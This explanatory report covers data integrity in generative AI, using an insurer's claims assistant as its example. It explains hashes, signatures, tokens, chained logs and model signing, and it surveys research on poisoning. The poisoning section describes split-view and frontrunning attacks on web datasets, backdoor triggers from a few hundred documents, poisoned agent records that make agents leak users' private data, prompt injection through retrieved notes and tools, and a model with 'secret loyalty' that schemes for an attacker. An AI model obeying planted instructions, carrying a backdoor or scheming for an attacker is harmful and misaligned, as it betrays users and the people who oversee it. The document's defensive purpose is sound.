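# Authentication, authorisation and continuous monitoring as protections for data integrity in generative AI

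## What data integrity means in a generative AI system

A generative AI system produces text, images or program code in answer to a request. The most familiar kind is the chatbot built on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on the text it learned from, the numbers that training produced, the instructions its operator wrote and the documents it looks up. Anyone who can alter this data can alter the answers. Data has integrity when it has not changed without permission and comes from a source people can trust. Three kinds of control protect that integrity. Authentication checks the identity of a person, program or file, authorisation decides what an authenticated person or program may read, change or run, and continuous monitoring repeats automatic checks while the system operates.

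Security specialists aim to protect three properties, confidentiality (keeping data secret), availability (keeping systems running) and integrity, and integrity has often been given the lowest priority. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney complained that computer security had followed the military's interest in preventing disclosure, whereas businesses worry most about someone falsifying their books. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) published that paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, along with the findings of a workshop it prompted. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a similar complaint about AI. They argue that companies have a commercial incentive to maintain availability, because outages cost them revenue, and that the research organisation RAND has produced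 a framework for defending against model theft, but they found no equivalent for tampering.

### The data behind one answer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) follows a single request through an assistant at an Indian insurer. A claims officer asks whether a particular home policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater), and what has happened to claim 4471. The software first converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It uses the embedding to search a store of policy documents and claims notes, ranks the results, and joins the best passages to the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The model then writes its answer. After reading it, the officer writes "not covered" on the file. Copies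 of the exchange stay in the conversation history, in the logs, and in a cache that may serve the next officer who asks a similar question.

If the assistant also fetches the claim's status from a live database, it needs tool descriptions, which are short texts that list the outside programs the model can call and describe what each one does. The full list of data to protect is below.

| Data | What it contributes to the answer | Who can normally change it |
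|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's general knowledge and habits | The model's developer; indirectly, anyone who publishes on a site the developer collects |
| Weights | The numbers in which training stored what the model learned | The developer; also the insurer, if it runs a downloaded copy |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, scope and rules | Insurer staff with permission to edit it |
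| Retrieved documents | The policy wording and the claims notes | Their authors, and anyone who can add to a source the store takes in |
| Memory and cache | Earlier exchanges and saved facts | Users, through what they type; the assistant, when it saves something; administrators |
| Tool descriptions | What the model believes its tools do | The tool's developer, often at another company |
| Logs | Nothing today, though they may feed later training; the evidence if someone disputes the claim | The logging software and its administrators |

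The insurer controls only part of this. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a company renting a proprietary model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini controls the prompt, the surrounding material and its own filters, but has only a contract to cover the weights, the training data, the timing of model updates and what the provider logs. A company that downloads an open-weight model controls everything after the download and can even remove the model's safety training, but it must itself vouch for the file.

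Write access to the document store deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A customer can write to the store by filing a support ticket that the software later indexes, and a colleague can by putting a file on a shared drive. Whatever the search retrieves reaches the model in the same stream of text as the system prompt, with no reliable marker separating instructions from material. The model may therefore obey a sentence in a claims note that tells it to treat the claim as covered. Unlike permission to add a record to an ordinary database, permission to add a document to this store gives some control over the program that reads it.

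An answer can also change when nobody has changed a document. If an engineer replaces the embedding model without converting the old documents again, comparisons between the question and those documents stop being meaningful, and the search returns different passages without warning. The versions and settings of such components therefore belong on the list too, though few people would think of them as data.

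### Unaltered, and sound to begin with

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published the guidance *AI Data Security* jointly with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A footnote quotes the definition of data integrity that American intelligence agencies use, taken from *The Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The glossary defines integrity as how far data "can be trusted due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformity with the rules on how it relates to other data. For data in transit, the definition narrows to how far the data has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE" (a non-person entity, such as a program).

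That footnote contains two different ideas. The narrow one, which concerns data in transit, is that the data has not changed since someone recorded it. The broad one is that the data deserved trust when it was recorded. ODNI defines three grounds for that trust: provenance, the data's origin and history of custody; lineage, the path it took and the alterations along the way; and pedigree, an assessment of its quality together with the processing that produced it.

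Data can be unaltered and still fail the broader test of integrity. If a clerk at the insurer types the wrong exclusion into a policy document, the file can sit unaltered for five years and be wrong the whole time. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) gives more serious examples. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. In a fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor fed bad readings to software that kept pushing the nose down. A check for alteration in transit would have found nothing wrong in either case. Encryption does not help either, because encrypting corrupted data preserves the errors.

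Darapaneni and colleagues define integrity more narrowly than the broad sense, as correctness in storage and processing. They treat fitness for use as data quality, which has a different owner. They separate the two with good reason, because a database can have every internal reference in order while its records are false, and a team that measures one property may believe it has measured both. ODNI lists integrity as one dimension of quality and accuracy as another. However, leaving soundness entirely to the quality team is a problem because quality teams look for mistakes. An attacker who plants a false document through an ordinary upload form alters no existing record and makes sure that the document does not look like a mistake.

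Provenance helps establish integrity in the broad sense but is not enough on its own. Content credentials are signed metadata that record who made a picture or document and who edited it. The NSA cautions that this metadata alone does not let anyone determine whether the content is "true". Readers learn who is responsible for the content but must still decide whether to believe it.

### Why a model that learns is harder to check

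In conventional software, a programmer writes each instruction, so a malicious change alters some line of code, and a reviewer can find it by comparing two versions. A language model learns its behaviour from examples, which gradually adjust billions of weights. Poisoning means putting harmful material among those examples. Banerjee and Aarne stress that a poisoned example leaves no code modification for a security tool to flag. Its influence is spread across weights that no one wrote or can interpret by reading them. Poisoning can require very few examples, with about 250 documents enough in one experiment.

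Clark and Wilson's integrity model relies on induction. If data starts in a valid state and people can change it only through approved procedures that preserve validity, it will still be valid after any number of changes. An empty database is a safe starting point because it contains nothing to corrupt, and an untrained network could serve the same purpose. But the model also requires every procedure to validate outside input or reject it, and a training run takes in far more text than its developer can validate. The induction therefore fails at the first training step that uses unchecked text.

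They added a second safeguard, which was to compare the data periodically with the real world, as a firm counts its stock once a year however careful its bookkeeping. In their comments after the workshop, they admitted that this works badly for data with no obvious external counterpart, such as forecasts. Model weights have the same problem, because there is nothing outside the system to check them against.

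Researchers disagree about how much inspecting a model's weights can reveal. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that it cannot verify a model's integrity, because a model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, the trigger) behaves normally the rest of the time. Banerjee and Aarne are a little more hopeful. They say that methods that examine a model's internals can often detect backdoors that questioning the model misses, though an attacker may design a backdoor to evade those methods too.

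The chance of discovery also depends on the attacker's goal. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which degrades a model, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Sabotage might leave a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests have a fair chance of catching it. Some forms of subversion are harder to catch than others. Evaluators can detect a general political slant by asking enough political questions, but a backdoor can stay inactive through every test and then, for example, insert security flaws only into code written for a government agency. The most extreme form Banerjee and Aarne describe is secret loyalty, in which a model would scheme for its attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and independence for this, but might gain them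 in the near future.

For the insurer, sabotage would mean an assistant that constantly gets policies wrong, and staff would complain within days. Subversion might mean an assistant that approves claims containing a certain odd phrase but is otherwise excellent, which would give staff a reason to trust it.

### Hashes, signatures, tokens and chained logs

Most technical protection for the narrow sense of integrity rests on the hash, a short value of fixed length computed from data. A toy version needs only a pencil. Give each letter its place in the alphabet and each digit its own value, and ignore spaces and line breaks. Start a running total at 0. For each character, multiply the total by 31, add the character's value and keep the last four digits. Here is an invented two-line file of cover limits, in thousands of rupees:

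```
water 10
fire 90
```

The total is 23 after the "w" and 714 after the "a". The "t" brings it to 22,154, which the rule cuts to 2154, and after the last character it is 4675. If one character is changed, so that the first line reads "water 90", the final total is 7563. Anyone who noted 4675 can tell that the file has changed, even without a copy of the original.

A real hash function such as SHA-256 returns 64 hexadecimal characters whether the file holds two lines or a model's entire weights. It is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. The toy hash has only 10,000 possible values, so a forger could find a harmful file that also hashes to 4675 by trying enough files. Even a good hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the reference value is stored. If a website offers a file and its hash side by side, an intruder who can replace the file can also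 replace the hash.

A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 11,413 and 3, and the private key is 7467. To sign the cover limits, their owner raises the hash, 4675, to the power 7467 and divides by 11,413. The remainder, 9532, is the signature. To check it, a reader cubes 9532, divides by 11,413 and gets the remainder 4675. She then hashes the file she received and compares the two numbers. They match if the file is the original, but not if it is the altered version, which hashes to 7563.

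An intruder who wants a valid signature for the altered file needs the private key. He could easily derive it by factoring 11,413 into 101 and 113, but nobody is known to have factored the 617-digit numbers in common use. Stealing the key is much simpler, and a signature made with a stolen key passes verification. The reader also needs some assurance that the public key belongs to the person she has in mind. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the owners of keys, provides this. If the private key is secure and its owner has been confirmed, the signature establishes who signed these exact bytes, though the owner may still have signed a file with the wrong cover limit.

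Programs prove their permissions with access tokens. Suppose the insurer's assistant has to look up claim 4471. It first authenticates to an identity service with its own key. The service issues a token, a small signed record that might name the assistant, permit it to read claims in this officer's queue and expire after fifteen minutes. The assistant attaches the token to its request. The database checks the signature, expiry time and permission, then returns the claim. It would reject a request to read claim 4472, which is in someone else's queue, or to edit claim 4471. However, many systems accept a token from whoever presents it, so a thief with a copy can do whatever the assistant could do with it until it expires.

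The remaining device, an append-only log, protects the record of what happened. Software can add entries to the log, but no one can remove or change an entry undetectably. Hashes can provide the detection. The same toy function works here if each entry's running total starts at the previous entry's hash instead of at 0, so that every hash depends on all the entries before it. Ben has just edited the cover limits and wants the log to show that Ken did it.

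| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Text after Ben's edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ana reads | 8233 | ana reads | 8233 |
| 2 | ben edits | 2551 | ken edits | 9550 |
| 3 | cal reads | 1254 | cal reads | 0813 |

If Ben changes only the name, the text of entry 2 no longer produces its stored hash. He can replace that hash, 2551, with 9550, but then entry 3 no longer matches, because starting from 9550, the words "cal reads" give 0813, and the log has 1254. In a log of a million entries, he would have to recompute every hash after his edit.

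A computer can recompute the chain in moments, though, and the recomputed chain is consistent from end to end. A copy of the original final value, 1254, would expose Ben's change if it were kept where he cannot alter it, whether with an auditor, in another company's system, or under a signature whose key he does not hold. He could also delete the last entry, and only the outside copy would reveal that. The NSA recommends a signed ledger of this general kind for training data, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. The chain protects entries only once they are in it. If Ben had logged in with Ken's password, entry 2 would have read "ken edits" from the start, and every hash would agree.

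### What each control can and cannot answer

Authentication checks the identity of a person or system. It cannot establish whether someone who enters a correct password is its owner, or whether the owner means well.

Authorisation determines whether a person or program may perform a particular action on particular data. The insurer's search software has to check this for every document, because a store of embeddings does not distinguish between users unless someone builds in that ability. A permitted change can still be unwise or incorrect. Schneier on Security, for example, traces Facebook's global outage of 2021 to a single mistaken command that automated systems failed to catch.

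Continuous monitoring checks whether anything has changed or is happening that should not. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, which could be every second for a log-in record or once a week for an archive. One useful check is to hash the weights of a running model at intervals and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for models in service but concede that it is much harder during training, when the weights keep changing and no stable reference hash exists.

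Monitoring compares a system's current state with a baseline, but it does not show whether the baseline was good. If the model had a backdoor when the insurer installed it, every later hash will match. Monitoring behaviour as well as files helps somewhat. NSA's rule of thumb is that slow deterioration suggests drift, the gradual, unintended change in inputs or performance, while an abrupt, dramatic shift suggests that someone is interfering. This seems reasonable as a first guess, but it would mislead if a patient attacker made small changes, and a dormant backdoor might not change the figures at all.

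### Limiting what one person can do

All three controls can let through a bad change by someone with valid permission, so organisations also try to limit what anyone can do with a single permission. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. The insurer's assistant answers questions, so it should be able to read claims but not edit them. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that excess permissions are usually left over from prototyping, when a developer granted broad access for convenience and nobody later withdrew it.

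Separation of duties means requiring two or more people or systems for a sensitive change. Clark and Wilson give the example of purchasing, where one employee requests the goods, another issues the order, another confirms the delivery and another authorises payment, so a thief would need accomplices at every step. Their most basic rule for computers was that whoever writes a procedure may not also run it. Applied to the insurer's assistant, this means that whoever drafts a new system prompt needs a colleague's approval to put it into service.

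Participants at the 1987 workshop called the Clark-Wilson model a useful first approximation, but neither complete nor fully consistent. Clark and Wilson themselves thought separation of duties was its least well understood part. Because two people can collude, the workshop suggested dividing a task between people whose motives conflict, but no program can judge motives. A computer also can't easily tell whether two accounts belong to one person, who could then approve his own changes. Clark and Wilson's answer was to apply separation of duties to registration as well, by requiring two people to register every new user.

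Banerjee and Aarne want AI developers to follow the same principle and require several people to authorise any change to a training dataset or any release of a model. They accept that such measures slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them. They also see a gap in these protections, since senior executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

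## Training data collected from the web

Access controls protect a dataset once a developer has it, but they do not protect the text and pictures on other people's websites, which supply much of a large model's training data. Anyone can publish a web page, and its owner can change it without telling the companies that train on it. A developer with excellent passwords, permissions and logs can therefore still collect bad material.

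Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set, and studied the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) identified two ways an outsider could insert such material, neither of which took much money or skill. They also warned the datasets' curators, several of whom have since added protections, so the paper's prices and percentages describe the web of 2022 and 2023.

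### Pictures that change after the list is made

LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses of pictures, with a caption for each. The curators left out the pictures themselves because storing them would cost a lot and raise problems of copyright and privacy. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever it finds. A picture the curators saw in 2021 may have been replaced by the time the program runs in 2023. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits such changes split-view poisoning.

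An attacker can gain control of part of a web dataset without breaking into anything, because website owners only rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and choose what it serves. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and kept the lapsed ones that a registrar was offering for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 pictures, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but COYO-700M was exposed from the day it was released. Its curators had taken nearly a year to gather their list, and by then domains costing under $1,000 already controlled 0.1% of the pictures.

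Even such small shares can do harm. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on a privately altered copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten object names, such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions with copies of a single unrelated picture. In six of the ten cases, the trained model labelled the unrelated picture as the object. In a similar test, the researchers tried to make a widely used safety filter reject harmless pictures as obscene, and succeeded for nine out of ten. In each case the altered pictures made up 0.00025% of the dataset.

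To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains per dataset, logged the visits and returned only an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Each domain's home page explained the study and gave a contact address, but nobody wrote to it. The team also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. The only match was a domain speculator whose site returned advertisements.

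### What the hash check costs

Hashes let a downloading program detect whether a picture has changed since the curator collected it. The curator computes each picture's SHA-256 hash at collection and publishes it beside the address and caption. The program later hashes whatever it fetches from that address and discards the file if the two values differ. The new owner of a lapsed domain can serve a different file, but cannot make its hash match. The NSA recommends this check and also advises curators to review their lists periodically and remove or flag any entry that has changed.

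Websites often resize pictures, crop them or save them in a new format for innocent reasons, and any of these changes alters the hash completely. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million pictures, with what the same addresses served in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. The hash check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. Since the team had found no attack on this dataset, nearly all of the 1.8 million were presumably harmless.

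Checking pictures with a perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of them. But perceptual hashes are designed for accidental changes and give little protection against someone who sets out to fool them.

By 2024, the curators of the datasets in the study and of three newer ones had responded very differently:

| Dataset | Hashes published | Weakness in practice |
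|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256 of each picture | Users can choose not to check |
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Cryptographic hash of each picture | Most download scripts ignore it |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash | Not secure against a deliberate attacker |
| VGG Face | None | No check possible |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | None | Their curators released them after the warning |

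The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-5B had earlier come with hashes, but these were computed from the text of each address and caption, so they would have matched whatever picture the address served.

When Carlini and colleagues submitted the work to a security conference, the reviewers complained that the attack succeeds only where people have left out standard protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had left it out. The reviewers were right that hashing is an old technique, but according to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's curators made the hashes optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

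Like any baseline, the published hash is also no help if the picture was already poisoned when the curator recorded it.

### An edit timed for the snapshot

In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker changes a web page just before it is copied for a training dataset. Wikipedia, for example, forbids programs from crawling the live site and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots, which many developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment is unlikely to be in the next snapshot. An edit made just before the copying program reaches the page is much more likely to be included, and it stays in the snapshot permanently even if volunteers soon remove it from the live page.

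English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and the 20th of each month. The copying takes nearly a day and proceeds through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach an article from the time it did so last month. Carlini and colleagues predicted most articles' times to within about half an hour of their best after-the-fact estimate, which was itself uncertain by about as much. They also found, from 18 months of public edit history, that about 32% of volunteers' corrections came more than an hour after the edit being corrected. From the prediction errors and correction times, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of articles into a snapshot.

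The researchers made no edits themselves, and their 6.5% estimate is not a forecast. The calculation ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocking of abusive accounts, but it also allows the attacker only one attempt per article. Smaller editions were often more exposed because their snapshots run faster and more predictably. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Models for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

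A hash of the snapshot would not help here, since the file is exactly what Wikipedia published. The remedy is to give volunteers more time to undo bad edits. If the copying program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure of success. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so the researchers estimate that this change would protect about 90% of articles. A more thorough option is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Both options depend on someone noticing the edit, and an attacker might make one that looks reasonable to a human reader.

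### Pages with no earlier copy

Developers also train most language models on fresh crawls of the open web, such as those of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies billions of pages. The curator of this data has no earlier version that anyone has vouched for, and so has no reference hash to compare it with. A change to a page is also not suspicious in itself, since some pages, such as a newspaper's front page, should change every day.

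Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many of them. An attacker would then have to control many sites at once. NSA repeats the suggestion, but such a rule would probably discard most original text, which appears in only one place. NSA calls filtering by the large developers "a best-effort endeavor" and advises organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data to avoid it until a better system of trust exists.

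The ordinary controls apply once the data arrives. NSA wants the developer to sign the dataset on receipt, verify the signature before each training run, and abort the run if the check fails. These steps protect a crawl from later tampering by an employee or an intruder, but the check will still pass if the crawl already contained poisoned pages when it was signed.

### How few documents are enough

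Until recently, researchers usually measured poisoning attacks as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models seemed fairly safe, because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text, as is normal practice. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

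Each poisoned document began with an excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then to produce gibberish. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly by how unpredictable the output became.

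The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, although the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training text. The same pattern appeared when a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters was trained to switch from English to German at a trigger. The number of poisoned examples used in training mattered far more than their share of the data.

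This finding does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt any model. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal. The AI company Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, cautions that earlier studies found it harder to implant subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

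Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. This is a fair point, but lapsed domains and predictable snapshots give attackers ways to get their pages in. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher planted text in public code repositories and, after DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on them, could use the text to bypass the model's safety rules.

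### Looking for 250 documents in 100 million

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 250 are bad, and asks reviewers to read 10,000 chosen at random. Each document has a 0.00025% chance of being bad, so the chance that all 10,000 are good is 0.9999975 to the power of 10,000, or about 97.5%. The reviewers therefore have about a 2.5% chance of finding a bad document. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents, which is ten years' work for one person at a minute per document.

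The calculation depends on reviewers recognising a bad document. They would surely notice a page that turns into random word fragments, and could then search the whole dataset for the unusual word that came before the fragments. They would have no such clue if a page was false but well written.

Automatic filters can check all the data, but they have to catch nearly all the poisoned text to stop an attack. Banerjee and Aarne consider a very large model trained on 100 trillion word fragments, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through, the attacker has to plant 250,000, which would still make up only 0.00029% of the data. This calculation assumes that the filter never rejects good text. If it wrongly rejected 1% of the good documents in the smaller example, the developer would lose a million of them to remove 250 poisoned ones.

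Filters can also break, or an insider can weaken them, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them.

### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

When poisoned examples are hard to find, a developer might add clean data instead of trying to remove them. NSA guidance recommends this where the poisoned examples are few. The added data, which can include slightly varied copies of existing examples, is meant to "outnumber" the poisoned ones until the model "forgets" them.

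Souly and colleagues found evidence against the advice. Besides the 72 models, they poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished model from Meta. (Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a model to a purpose.) The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the backdoor's success, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

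When the team stopped adding poisoned text and continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text alone, its language-switching backdoor slowly faded. A developer might use this by saving the most carefully checked data for the end of training. But the backdoor faded unevenly across the three versions they tried, and the team drew no general rule from the result.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that adding clean data could create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone had failed to produce. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had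 written for other users. This copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they mentioned another name or no name.

Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German. The team found the same effect with a harmful trait, using examples in which a model games its tests when instructed to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. Training on a mix of these and clean examples, with only a fifth of the data poisoned, raised the figure to 15.7%.

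Their explanation starts from an ambiguity. Every poisoned example has two features, the number task and the name Michael, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to settle on the task, which makes up most of each example, and since ordinary questions do not involve number lists, the German never appears. Clean lists show the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for L, the fraction of the trait that appears when someone mentions the name in an ordinary question:

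```
L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))
```

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they are the same apart from the trigger. The constants a and c express how much evidence it takes in training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, and c is much larger because a name is a small part of a prompt. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 if there is no clean data. It rises to 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and to 0.76 with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, L stays at 0.03 however much the developer adds. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so its closeness to the measured 72% is not evidence that the formula is correct. The formula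 also does not explain why one of their models learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

The two studies seem to disagree about clean data because they varied different kinds of it. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and that the model refused. The contrast that Clarke and colleagues consider decisive was therefore present from the start, and Souly and colleagues increased the number of ordinary instructions. Clarke and colleagues also tried ordinary instructions. When these replaced all the clean number lists, no German appeared, and when they replaced half, the backdoor weakened but survived.

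Clean data sometimes helps. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference ratings used in training did not produce a general backdoor. In their own number experiment, the effect also declined when the poison became extremely sparse. They tested only fine-tuning, on two small language models and an image classifier, so their results don't show whether the same happens when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

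Still, the advice to outnumber poisoned data with clean data looks unsafe as a general rule. Clarke and colleagues saw the strongest effect when the clean data was closest to the poisoned data. Slightly varied copies of existing examples are about as close as clean data can get, although the researchers did not test such copies. Their results also undermine the precaution of training a trial model on one supplier's data before mixing it with everything else, because the trial does not test the mixture. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

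### Poisoned records of agents at work

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools or browsing websites. Developers often train a small agent on records of what a larger one saw and did next. An insurer might buy such records to train its own claims agent. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) corrupted some of the records used for training to plant a backdoor, which made the agent send a user's private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

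In a test using a simulated shop, researchers added poisoned records to about 4,000 good ones. Forty poisoned records had no effect. With 80, the agent leaked data in about 1% of the tasks that contained the trigger, and with 100 it did so in 97%. This jump resembles the one between 100 and 250 documents in the work of Souly and colleagues. A developer who finds that a small number of poisoned records is harmless therefore cannot assume that a slightly larger number would be too. In a web-browsing test with 45,000 good records, the backdoor began to appear at 225 poisoned ones. The poisoned agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well as cleanly trained agents did, so their performance on those tasks did not reveal the backdoor.

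Four off-the-shelf models built to detect harmful content did poorly at screening the shop records. The most sensitive caught 7.8% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the good ones, largely because shop records are full of addresses and card numbers. None of the others caught more than 4.3%. The poisoned records are hard to detect because sending data to a server is often a legitimate part of an agent's job, and only the context shows that a particular transfer is wrong.

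Further training on thousands of clean records did not remove the backdoor either. The agents still leaked data in more than 90% of shop tasks with the trigger and in all the web tasks. This result is worse than the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw, but the test was also harsher, because poisoned records had made up a quarter or a half of the original training data. Scanning the finished model is another option, but it also has problems.

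The attacker may not need to supply the records. Boisvert and colleagues also placed malicious instructions in a website and a tool that the larger agent used while the developer was recording it. The larger agent sometimes followed them, and the smaller agent learned to repeat these mistakes from the recordings. Training raised the rate at which the smaller agent followed the same instructions from 17% to 100% in the shop and from 41% to 92% on the web. The developer had trained the weakness into the model, whereas a poisoned document read at answer time can misdirect a single answer. One screening model did much better on these web records, catching 69% with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned records, above the 225 at which the backdoor had begun to appear.

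Signatures would not have revealed the problem, because the developer's own agent made the records and nobody altered them afterwards. A history of each record would be more useful. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to store the source address and collection time of web data, the name of the model that generated any synthetic data, and a log of every later change. This history would not expose a malicious website on the day the agent visited, but if someone identified the site a month later, the developer could find every record that came from it, remove them and train again.

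## Signed model files and hidden backdoors

A trained model is distributed as a set of files, and anyone who handles those files before they reach the user can alter them. The insurer might download a model from a hub (a website where publishers share models) or copy it from a colleague's drive. Model signing lets the insurer check that its copy matches what the publisher released. But the signature is still valid if the publisher released a model with a backdoor, so researchers have also been building scanners to search for backdoors.

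### One signature for three files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, announced a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers all the files a model needs. These usually include the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's layout, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model works with and turns its output back into text. Here is an invented model small enough to sign by hand:

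```
config:     layers 2
tokenizer:  yes 1
            no 2
weights:    3 8 5 1
```

The publisher first hashes each file. The toy hash from the cover-limits example gives 8192 for the configuration, 8391 for the tokenizer and 7217 for the weights. The publisher then lists the hashes in a manifest:

```
config 8192
tokenizer 8391
weights 7217
```

The same function gives 3686 for the manifest. The publisher signs this number with the toy private key from the same example and gets 4813. The manifest and signature go into a separate file beside the model, so the publisher does not have to alter the model's own files.

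The insurer first checks the signature by using the public key to turn 4813 back into 3686, which matches the hash of the manifest it received. It can now trust the manifest, provided that the public key really belongs to the publisher. It then hashes the three files on its own disk and compares each result with the hash in the manifest.

Suppose an intruder at the hub has replaced the tokenizer with one that maps "yes" to 2 and "no" to 1, and left the other files unchanged. A claims officer asks whether a policy covers a burst geyser. The model correctly outputs 1, its number for "yes", but the new tokenizer decodes it as "no".

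| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file received |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 8192 | 8192 |
| Tokenizer | 8391 | 8181 |
| Weights | 7217 | 7217 |

The check fails on the tokenizer, whereas a check of the weights alone would have passed. If the intruder also changes 8391 to 8181 in the manifest, the manifest's hash becomes 8743 and no longer matches the 3686 in the signature. He would need the publisher's private key to sign the new hash.

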